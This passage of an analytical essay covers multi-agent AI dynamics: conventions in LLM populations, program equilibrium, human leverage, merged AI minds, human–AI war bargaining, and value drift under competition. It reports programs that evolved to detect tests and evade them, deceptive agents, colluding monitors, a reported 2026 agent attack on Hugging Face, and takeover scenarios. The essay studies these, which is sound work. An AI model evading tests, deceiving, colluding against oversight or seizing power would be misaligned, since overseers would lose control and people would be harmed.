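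It is unclear how closely AI systems would resemble these players, who cannot talk to one another and face random payoffs. Real agents could notice that they were going in circles and sign a contract to stop. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos can arise even with two players and two moves each, but leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would behave in the same way. Galla and Farmer conjecture that in some games they would, because when the chaos involves enough variables at once, past play contains too little pattern for any learner to exploit, however clever it is. If that is right, making AI systems more intelligent wouldn't by itself make their interactions more orderly.

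### Strategies that nobody included

A model of evolution can only show what happens among the strategies its author included. García and Traulsen illustrate this with a five-player public goods game in which contributions triple in value and players can stay out for a small fixed payoff. The original version had four strategies: contributing, contributing and punishing free riders, free riding, and staying out. Cooperation did well in the long run.

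Cooperation did equally well under strong selection with nine strategies, when participants could punish any other participant. But when players could also punish those who stayed out, and those who stayed out could punish in return, there were 24 strategies and cooperation collapsed. Staying out had let populations escape general free riding, but it stopped working once others could punish those who did it. A modeller who had considered only the first two versions would have confidently and wrongly predicted that cooperation would survive in the third.

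In standard models of reputation, all agents use the same rule to decide who deserves a good reputation. García and Traulsen describe a version in which agents could adopt any of 16 rules, which raised the number of strategies from 4 to 64. Cooperation collapsed here too, because agents that behaved alike earned the same payoffs whichever rule they held, so the rules drifted. This is a reason to be cautious about the more hopeful results on reputation among AI systems, at least where the systems could change how they judge one another.

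Researchers who evolve programs meet this problem in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from dozens of them. In one case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster at copying themselves. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them, which kept them from being deleted.

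Ofria then made the test inputs match those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so a share of the programs always passed the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Sara Mitri and her colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and could signal with a blue light. Where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, some competitors evolved to light up beside the poison. The researchers had expected competing robots just to keep their lights off near food. In other experiments, robots still lit up when they found food, but drove behind it so the others couldn't see the light.

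Lehman and colleagues chose 32 cases from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such surprises are. The researchers in these cases could usually work out afterwards what had happened, correct the fault and start again. People might not get a second attempt with a population of AI systems that already ran much of the economy.

### Agents more capable than the forecaster

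An ordinary chess player can predict that a champion program will beat her, because she knows that it plays to win and plays well. But she can't foresee every move it will make. If she could, she could play as well as the program by making those moves herself. Similarly, people might foresee that a very capable AI negotiator would get a good deal, but not how it would do so.

This shortcut is much less useful when several such agents face one another. They can't all win, and knowing that each is very skilled isn't enough to predict which will prevail or what they will agree on.

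A forecaster could try copying the agents and running them, which nobody can do with people. But Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that for many programs, there is no way to know the outcome without running them. A full simulation of an AI population would need about as much computing power as the population itself, plus a detailed copy of its surroundings, including the people in them. It would also have to run faster than the real population to be useful as a forecast.

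Researchers already have to take shortcuts to simulate large populations of AI agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that repeatedly chose between two words. Querying a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so the researchers used tables of how likely each model was to choose each word, given what it remembered. This was practical because the agents remembered only five interactions. If each interaction can go four ways, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible full memories. Nobody could draw up such a table for agents that read long documents and write their own software.

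People could, however, use AI systems to make forecasts, which would narrow the gap in ability. They would then need a reason to trust the forecasts, particularly if the forecasting systems had a stake in the result.

### How groups of language models behave

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides some direct evidence about how groups of language models reach agreement. In each group, 24 copies of a model interacted in random pairs. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if their letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 also settled on a single letter.

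Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any memories chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. By their third interaction they chose it about 56 per cent of the time. This happened because agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed in the opposite order returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M's slight lead then grew, because agents that met M more often used it more.

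A developer who tested one fresh agent would have found no bias. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally that companies develop and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Like the Center on Long-Term Risk, it warns that agents can come into conflict even if each pursues its owner's goals. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can also build up. If 20 agents pass work along a chain and each gets its part right 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right only 82 per cent of the time. Agents may also cooperate when people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

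Hammond and colleagues add that a group may develop dangerous goals or abilities that none of its members has alone. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also went well outside their task by acting together.

Conventions can also break down. Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other one, and with enough of them the rest of the group switched. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25 per cent in similar experiments with people. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but the range is too wide to support a rule of thumb.

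The position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a network in which a few had many contacts and most had few. Committed agents scattered at random typically had to make up 16 per cent of the population to overturn a convention. The threshold was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions and 35 per cent if they held the worst-connected ones. It may also matter whether agents choose their own contacts. According to *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that could form their own networks while discussing politics sorted themselves into like-minded clusters, whereas a single camp came to dominate when the network was random or fixed.

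### Forecasting broad tendencies

These experiments show how sensitive groups can be, but their results also have a good deal of regularity. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run. In 40 of them, the same word won most of the time, regardless of the network or population size. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, a different word won when each agent had only a few contacts. Someone who knew the model and the words could usually have predicted the winner without knowing who was talking to whom.

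The best evidence that such behaviour can be predicted comes from Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. To predict how far a post would spread, they first questioned single agents 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. Predictions calculated from the answers closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a few initial sharers could set off a cascade.

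The calculations worked only if the measurements included how many contacts an agent had. An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Forecasts that used only the fraction of contacts, which is the same in both cases, were wrong. Testing agents one at a time can therefore show how a group will behave, provided the tests reproduce what each agent would see inside the group.

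This is a success, but in a favourable setting. All the agents used the same small model, had no memory and could only answer yes or no. They couldn't learn, invent a strategy or outwit the researchers. Baumann and Starnini say that such close agreement should be expected from agents that respond only to their current input.

The long-run average of a system's behaviour can be predictable even when the behaviour itself is chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a model inspired by a well-known economics puzzle about a bar. Everyone wants to go if less than 60 per cent of the population will be there, and to stay at home otherwise. If people adjust quickly to past crowds, they overreact, and attendance can swing chaotically from night to night. Bielawski and colleagues proved that long-run average attendance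 still approaches 60 per cent. The same reasoning would apply to AI agents choosing between two data centres that both slow down as they fill up.

Ecology has similar successes. A simple theory predicts that a feeding place with twice as much food as another will attract twice as many animals, since each will then get an equal share. García and Traulsen note that long-term studies of wild fish and controlled experiments have confirmed this kind of prediction, although the theory ignores how any particular fish moves. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments with people that predicted where a tipping point would lie from measurable features of the group, but warns that social simulations built on language models are still unreliable.

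Several claims about AI populations are of this broad kind, and each leaves related details open.

| Fairly predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|
| Variants that gain more computing power will spread while their advantage lasts and successors inherit it | Which traits will bring that advantage after many redesigns |
| Repeated dealings, visible records and enforceable contracts will make cooperation more common | Who will cooperate with whom, and how they will divide the gains |
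| Agents that gain by matching one another's choices will tend to form conventions | When a committed group will overturn a convention |
| Rivals with long memories will be less likely to settle down as their number grows | What any one of them will be doing at a given time |
| Tests that reward only results will favour agents that exploit flaws in the tests | Which flaws they will find |

Hendrycks's forecast that influential AI systems will be selfish is also broad, but it holds only if selfishness is an advantage. The predictions in the left-hand column likewise hold only under certain conditions, which AI systems could change by redesigning their successors or their environment. For instance, they could learn to falsify the records on which reputations depend.

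Averages can also leave out what people care about most. Attendance at the bar can average 60 per cent even if the bar is nearly empty or dangerously full on many nights, and Bielawski and colleagues show that these swings leave the population worse off than a steady 60 per cent would. If AI systems controlled weapons or power grids, a single bad outcome could matter more than the average of all the others.

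How AI systems would treat people could be either a broad tendency or a detail. If they treated people well only in return for resources or services, economists might be able to forecast roughly how that treatment would change as people had less to offer. But it might depend instead on a convention about who counts as a member of the group, and more than one such convention could be stable. Which convention took hold would then depend on early events, as did the side of the road each country drives on. People's choices about the first systems could be among those events, and could have a lasting effect even if nobody could predict it.

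## Could humans take part as equals in coordination among AI systems?

If AI systems come to share conventions about whom to trade with and whom to protect, people will want a say in those conventions. To take part as equals, they would have to keep pace with the systems, make promises the systems could check, and offer enough to make a deal worthwhile. Humans are bad at keeping pace and somewhat better at making promises that can be checked, and for now they have a lot to offer.

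### Keeping pace

In the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, high-frequency trading programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. No person could have approved each of those trades in that time. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses the crash as an example of what can go wrong when algorithms interact.

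People can have a say in how a market works without approving every trade. Legislatures write trading rules over months or years, and a treaty that took a decade to negotiate can still settle a border for a century. Slowness is a bigger handicap when someone breaks an agreement. In the example of two agents that earn 3 units each per round by exchanging good data, suppose there is again a 90 per cent chance of another round. An agent that starts sending junk gets 5 units a round until its partner reacts, and 1 a round after that. If the partner takes six rounds to react, cheating earns an expected total of 28.7 units, compared with 30 for honest dealing. If the partner takes seven rounds, cheating earns 30.9. An AI system might therefore deal honestly with fast partners and cheat slow ones, even if both would retaliate equally hard.

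People could let AI representatives negotiate and retaliate for them, much as clients use lawyers. But they would need a reason to trust representatives that work too fast for them to follow.

### How AI systems could check one another

AI systems may be able to build trust in ways that humans can't. One system could read another's code or internal states, or run a copy of it to see how it would respond to an offer. Systems could share memories, or build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. They could also forget on purpose. For example, a copy of one system could inspect another's confidential records, report only whether they were in order, and then erase its memory of them.

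Even systems with nearly identical aims could need such devices. Conitzer describes two agents that each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100. Both care most about the quality of the whole, which is set by the lower choice, but each does slightly better by being the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112 and leaves the other with 90. The other then does best by dropping to 80, and this continues until both choose 0 and get 11 each.

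How much of this will be possible is uncertain. Companies guard their models' weights, and an AI system that receives a copy of another's code may be unable to tell whether the other is running it. A neural network is also much harder to read than an ordinary program, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than written by programmers.

### Programs that read each other's code

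The theory starts from the simpler case in which programs are fully readable. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before it moves. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used above, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get 1 at most, so neither gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, and it makes cooperation stable even if the players meet only once. Tennenholtz also proved that readable programs can sustain, in a single game, much the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows in repeated games. Reading code therefore makes good deals possible, but it also allows lopsided ones and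 doesn't determine which deal the players will reach.

Exact matching is fragile because two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a more tolerant program in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without checking the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and each level above copies it. A program that always defects gets only 1.2 on average against this program.

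*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

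DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit on proof length is high enough. Most people don't expect this. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff, around 95 per cent guessed that the copies would defect. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. But anyone who reads the code can see that if a short proof of cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the copies can find the proof they need.

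By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") will find a proof that both defect, and so they do, even though each cooperates by default. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CUPOD meets DUPOC. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers this question with a computer-checked proof. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

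How well these programs do depends on how much checking they can do. A version of CUPOD that considers only proofs of ten characters will cooperate even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. People who trusted AI systems by default and could check them only briefly would be in a similar position. If they instead required proof of cooperation, they would be safe from exploitation, but they would lose every deal with a system too complicated for them to check.

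### Tests with language models

Proving what a stranger's program will do is rarely practical. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three entries made no use of it and played at random. Language models may do better because they can judge what a program is likely to do without proving it.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers disguised the strategies' names and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish, though random strategies were harder to judge.

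Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games, and let them see their opponent's previous program before writing the next. They told some agents to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. They used the scores to calculate which type would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the score-maximisers took over from any starting mix. So being able to read code did not guarantee that cooperation would win. After the first round, the programs made less use of the opponent's code, and the agents mostly adapted to what had happened in earlier rounds.

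Glass replaced code with short written descriptions of strategies. In each round, one player controls 60 units, reads the other's strategy, and either shares the units equally or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy implied. Among nine strategies, one that shared only with those that would share with it scored highest. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last. Each extra unit matters less to a player that already has many, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, and players benefit from looking trustworthy.

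This is encouraging for weak parties, since the recipient in each round has no power. But every strategy also gets a turn holding the power, so a player that takes in one round may lose out in a later one. An AI system that never expected to depend on humans would not have this reason to share with them.

### What humans can promise, and what they can check

Humans can't publish their own source code, but institutions usually represent them in important agreements. Critch and colleagues point out that companies can read each other's bylaws, which makes them somewhat like programs with readable code. They imagine two institutions that have inspected each other's rules, culture and staff, and that will each cooperate once they know the other will. The two could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction would be self-fulfilling even without a penalty for breaking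 it.

A weak group can even make more credible promises than its stronger neighbours. Amish communities in North America, which reject much modern technology, can negotiate lower medical fees because doctors know that members won't sue, since the community reliably expels anyone who does.

Humans will probably find it harder than AI systems will to check what an AI system promises. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their behaviour without changing what the other sees, reading each other's programs adds no new stable outcomes in which the players don't randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is still mutual defection. Their example is testing a system from outside, which fails if the system can tell a test from real use, as Ofria's self-copying programs could. People who know an AI system only through such tests would have little basis for trusting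 it, while AI systems that could inspect its internal workings might have a good one.

At present, though, developers have full access to the weights of their own models, while rival AI systems usually don't. People could keep this advantage for some time if they learned to interpret those weights. They also have reason to be careful about how much AI systems can see of one another. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with simple programs, greater transparency led to more cooperation, which would be unwelcome between AI systems assigned to monitor each other.

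### Merged minds

In his San Diego talk, Millidge also considered what AI systems could build if coordination became very easy. Human empires stop growing partly because their rulers must rely on other people. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land has to worry that the general will try to replace him, and his tax collectors may keep the taxes. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge compares the possible result to the step from single cells to animals, with separate minds becoming specialised parts of a much larger one.

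A merged mind would have to stop its members from copying themselves for their own ends, much as animals have to stop their own cells from multiplying at the body's expense. Millidge calls this problem "mind cancer". Distance would make it worse, because signals take several minutes to cross a structure built around a star and more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri. Remote parts would have to act alone and might drift away from the original goals, so a merged mind could extend only as far as it could trust them.

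Within those limits, joining might become more attractive than staying independent, and a world of many AI systems could turn into a singleton. Millidge expects such a singleton to have less arbitrary values than an AI that seized power alone, because others would join only if they could accept its aims. He also suggests that minds might merge for a while and then separate again, as the cells of slime moulds do.

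If AI systems merged, the outcome for people would depend largely on whose agreement the merger needed. Two systems that held 70 and 30 per cent of the world's resources could design a successor that weighted their goals in that proportion. People who could neither join nor obstruct the merger would get no weight of their own. Their interests would count only as far as one of the merging systems already cared about them.

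### Ants, dogs and cats

People who expect AI systems to ignore humans often remark that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) disputes the usual explanation that ants are too weak to have anything worth buying. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks and chase away pests. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day. The obstacle is that people can't explain the job to ants, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. AI systems will be able to talk to humans, so this obstacle won't apply.

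Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that humans would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But humans could still offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey for leaving a house, both sides would gain. The offer has value only as long as removing people by force would be worse for the AI systems than compensating them for moving.

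Dogs are a problem for Grace's argument. They understand commands and rewards, and people find them very useful, but people and dogs are hardly trading partners. People decide what a dog gets for its work, and over many generations they have bred dogs that were content with those terms. Humans as a group might also fail to keep their side of a bargain. One reader guessed that between 0.1 and 20 per cent of people, depending on the population, would try to sabotage a "leave and we won't kill you" agreement.

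Cats do well with humans despite having little power. They get people to feed them, stroke them and often pay for their medical care. But people also coordinate, through social pressure and the veterinary profession, to have cats neutered, and cats can't take part in that discussion. Humans in a similar position might live comfortably but have no say while AI systems decided how many humans there should be.

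### Would AI systems' law protect humans?

AI systems with different aims may want property law for their own dealings. Some people hope that this law would protect humans too, because an AI that robbed people would look untrustworthy to other AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems could respect each other's property but not ours, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen isn't expected to steal from his neighbours.

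Yudkowsky and Soares also ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board marked with options. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the real power, although nobody could say when or how. In their view, AI systems that wanted a trustworthy arbiter could jointly supervise the building of a new AI, but humans couldn't safely take part because they couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

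The hen example shows that a legal system can leave out those who can't defend themselves. But hens have never owned property, whereas AI systems would start out under laws that give humans nearly all of it. An AI system that had bought a data centre from a company would own it under the same law that protected the company's other assets, so cancelling human titles could cast doubt on its own. The systems could avoid this by agreeing on a clear line between humans and AI, much as colonial powers took other people's land while keeping strict property law at home.

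The weaker AI systems might object to a line that excluded humans if they feared that the stronger ones would later redraw it to exclude them too. One strategy in Glass's tournament, called Chivalry, treats every player as that player would treat someone who always shares. A player who takes from the defenceless therefore loses the help of everyone who follows Chivalry. With Glass's payoffs, robbing defenceless players is worthwhile only if they outnumber Chivalry's followers by more than five to one.

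Chivalry, a strategy that protects the defenceless, came third of nine in the tournament. The second-place strategy offered no such protection and did not share with unconditional sharers, because their generosity keeps exploiters going. Both strategies can sustain a cooperative population. The tournament therefore suggests that AI systems could maintain a norm of protecting humans, but gives little reason to think they would adopt it.

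### Bargaining under the threat of war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and have different goals. He uses the reasoning the Center on Long-Term Risk applies to conflict between AI systems, and argues that disagreements about who would win and doubts about each other's promises would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

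Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. This uncertainty alone wouldn't make the two sides disagree about their chances, since both could be equally unsure. But they may analyse evidence differently, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, which amounts to assuming a 100 per cent chance of human victory.

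Humans would also expect AI systems to grow stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, and might be tempted to attack before that happened. Sudden jumps leave less room for bargaining than gradual changes in power do. Some of the most important agreements would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems in every later negotiation, while letting them improve themselves would weaken humans. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would shift power slightly toward the AI systems.

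Goldstein's most original point concerns the limits that keep wars from becoming total. He gives the following payoffs, with the humans' first in each pair:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but restraint is worthwhile for either side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often reached that level of confidence without talking, by relying on focal points, limits that stand out to everyone, such as stopping at a river, sparing civilians or avoiding nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human ones. Goldstein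 mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that enemies publish "price lists" for the damage they might do. Humans and AI systems could match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AI systems that are far more powerful than humans, because such systems would lose almost nothing by going to war. Suppose humans have a 1 per cent chance of winning a war over resources worth 100. If the war would destroy 20, the AI systems can expect 79.2 from fighting, so peace is better for them as long as humans keep less than 20.8. If it would destroy only 0.1, they can expect 98.9, so peace is better for them only if humans keep less than about 1.1. Humans have almost no hope of winning in either case, but in the first they are protected by the damage that a war would do.

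### Which protections depend on leverage

For now, humans have a lot of leverage. They own the chips, power stations and buildings that AI systems run on, and they control the courts and the police. An AI system trying to keep running has good reason to deal with them, even if they are slow and hard to trust. This leverage would weaken as AI systems became able to maintain and defend their own hardware. Trade would last longer if people kept some skills that AI systems lacked, but it also depends on people being useful, or at least hard to remove.

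Institutions could outlast the conditions that produced them. AI systems that didn't trust each other might all prefer existing courts to new ones designed by a rival. Human law is also a focal point for these systems, since they have learned about it from the same human writing. The Foresight Institute hopes to build institutions that future agents would rather join than replace. Humans would need leverage to set up such institutions, but perhaps less to maintain them, because a single AI system that broke the rules would face opposition from all the others.

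The same abilities that could help AI systems keep agreements could also help them abandon agreements together. People keep driving on the same side of the road partly because it is hard for everyone to switch at the same time. AI systems that could read each other's intentions and commit to a plan within seconds might find it easy to replace human law with something that suited them better. Institutions would then protect humans only as long as enough AI systems wanted them to.

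AI systems that valued human welfare for its own sake would have a reason to protect people who had no bargaining power left. They could represent people in negotiations that were too fast or too complicated for humans to follow, and insist on terms that people couldn't have won for themselves. People would not need to be equals in that case, but they would need those systems to keep valuing human welfare, and to remain powerful enough to influence other systems, while competing with systems that cared about other things.

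## Does competition change the values AI systems start with?

Competition could deprive people of AI systems that care about them, either by changing those systems' values or by leaving the systems too weak to matter. How long the values AI systems start with will last therefore depends on whether competition keeps reshaping the values of the most powerful systems or those values eventually become fixed.

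### Three possible futures

A singleton might learn to rewrite itself without changing its goals. The goals it had when it took control would then shape the rest of history.

Alternatively, many AI systems across the whole economy might design better successors, which go on to design better ones. If every system can make sure its successors share its values exactly, the original mix of values becomes permanent. For example, if 30 per cent of the world's computing power serves human welfare at the start, about 30 per cent will still serve it a million years later.

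Many systems may also keep competing, with none able to fully guarantee what its successors will value. Values would then keep changing, partly by chance and partly because some values help the systems that hold them gain resources. This is value-competition coupling, in which competition keeps changing which values the most influential agents hold. A single dominant system, or successors that perfectly preserve their predecessors' values, would end the coupling and produce lock-in, in which the dominant values stop changing and determine the long-run future.

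### Can agents with good values copy the winners?

One argument that competition will change AI systems' values is that some values make better competitors. An AI that enjoys hard work will probably gain more computing power than one that spends its time on simulated pleasures. Some early evidence of such differences comes from programs that write software. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents sets of values from a psychological theory of basic human values and kept those values fixed while the agents improved themselves over several rounds. Valuing openness to change raised the agents' scores on data they had not seen. Valuing conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security, lowered their scores below those of agents given no values. The differences shrank when agents could revise their own values.

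If hard-working rivals are pulling ahead, a patient agent can work just as hard now and enjoy the proceeds later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized this idea. He supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power that can serve any purpose later. An AI whose goal is to make paper clips and an AI whose goal is for people to flourish could build the same factories, make the same alliances and train the same successors, differing only in what they eventually did with their resources.

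If this is right, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, and people who start with most of the world's resources can expect to keep most of them. Christiano used the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. He accepted, for example, that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, though he expected this to give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage.

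Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. He also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. An AI that deferred to its owner's mistakes would do worse than a rival with no owner. Christiano answered that the owner wouldn't have to understand the strategy, because she could tell her AI to gain influence for her and keep her in control of it. But he agreed that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time", and he counted this as another way the assumption could fail.

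### The cost of faithful successors

An AI system that builds up resources now to spend later serves its values only if whoever spends them still has those values. By then the system may have redesigned or replaced itself thousands of times. Making sure that each new version wants the same things takes time and computing power, and it rules out promising designs that the system can't verify. An agent that is happy for its successors to be powerful, whatever they value, avoids these constraints. A careful rival can't do the same without giving up the values it is trying to protect.

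Suppose that three lineages differ only in how thoroughly they check their successors, and that successors whose values have changed grow just as fast as the others in their lineage. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Checking | Growth per generation | Resources that pass to changed values | Growth of resources under the original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 1.2% |
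| Moderate | 8% | 1% | 6.9% |
| Exhaustive | 5% | 0% | 5.0% |

Moderate checking does best, even judged by the original values. After 100 generations, systems with those values control about six times as many resources in the moderately careful lineage as in the exhaustively careful one. However, they control only 37 per cent of the moderately careful lineage's resources. Descendants with other values control the rest, and they give selection new variation to act on.

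Competition can therefore favour a level of stability that is high but below the maximum. Agents lose their values quickly if they care too little about their successors, and fall behind if they care too much. Indifference could also spread. In the table, the lineage that does no checking largely loses its original values, but it grows faster overall than either of the others if its successors inherit its indifference. However, designers that neglected their successors entirely would sometimes build ones that were incompetent or that turned on them.

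In a loose parallel from human history, countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but the colonies still spread the parent country's language and law. The societies that try hardest to stop their members' beliefs from changing are not the most powerful ones today.

The best level of stability probably depends on how much an AI system can gain by moving quickly. If it has found a new region of space or a new kind of computer, whoever moves first can take the resources, and creating a risky successor might be worthwhile. If other systems already hold everything, growth is slow on average and there is less to gain from recklessness.

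### Small disadvantages and long periods

Even a slight cost can matter if it lasts. Take a population in which agents with good values hold 99 per cent of all resources and grow by 5 per cent per period, while a rival group holds 1 per cent and grows by 6 per cent. After *n* periods, the ratio of the rival group to the others is

(1/99) × (1.06/1.05)ⁿ

which passes 1 after about 485 periods. If the rival group grows by 10 per cent, it takes the lead after about 99 periods. With periods of a month, that would be about 40 years in the first case and 8 in the second.

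The result is very different if the handicap is temporary. Suppose everyone grows at the same rate after the first 50 periods. The rival that had been growing by 6 per cent ends up with 1.6 per cent of all resources, and the one that had been growing by 10 per cent ends up with 9.4 per cent. Even a huge one-time loss does limited damage. If agents with good values lost nine tenths of their resources, they would still hold 91 per cent of what remained.

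The handicap doesn't have to disappear completely, either. If the gap in logarithmic growth between 5 and 6 per cent narrows by a hundredth of its size every period, the rival's size relative to the others grows by a factor of 2.6 over all future time, which leaves it with about 2.5 per cent.

A late start or a clumsy first attempt at alignment would do little harm in the long run, as long as the people concerned survived it and caught up. The effort of checking a successor's values is more worrying because it may recur with every redesign. It would stop mattering if AI systems ran out of better designs or found a way to verify those values with almost no effort.

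### Carlsmith's locusts

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, assumes that people have solved technical alignment and that human workers can no longer compete with machines. He asks whether good values could still compete under those conditions. Human values might, because labour and the values that direct it can come from different places. When a parent hires a security guard, for example, the guard's labour serves the parent's values.

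He separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is the multipolar trap that Alexander described. If several parties race to settle the universe and burn huge amounts of resources to go faster, all of them would prefer a slower race, even though agreements to slow down are hard to make and enforce.

The other problem is that some values may give the agents that hold them a competitive advantage. Carlsmith's main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An AI that wanted paper clips would need the galaxy to make them from, so it would never do this and would gladly agree to a slower race. The locust would refuse, because burning the galaxy is part of what it wants. Agents with good values can't copy the locust either, because they would be destroying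 the things they wanted resources for.

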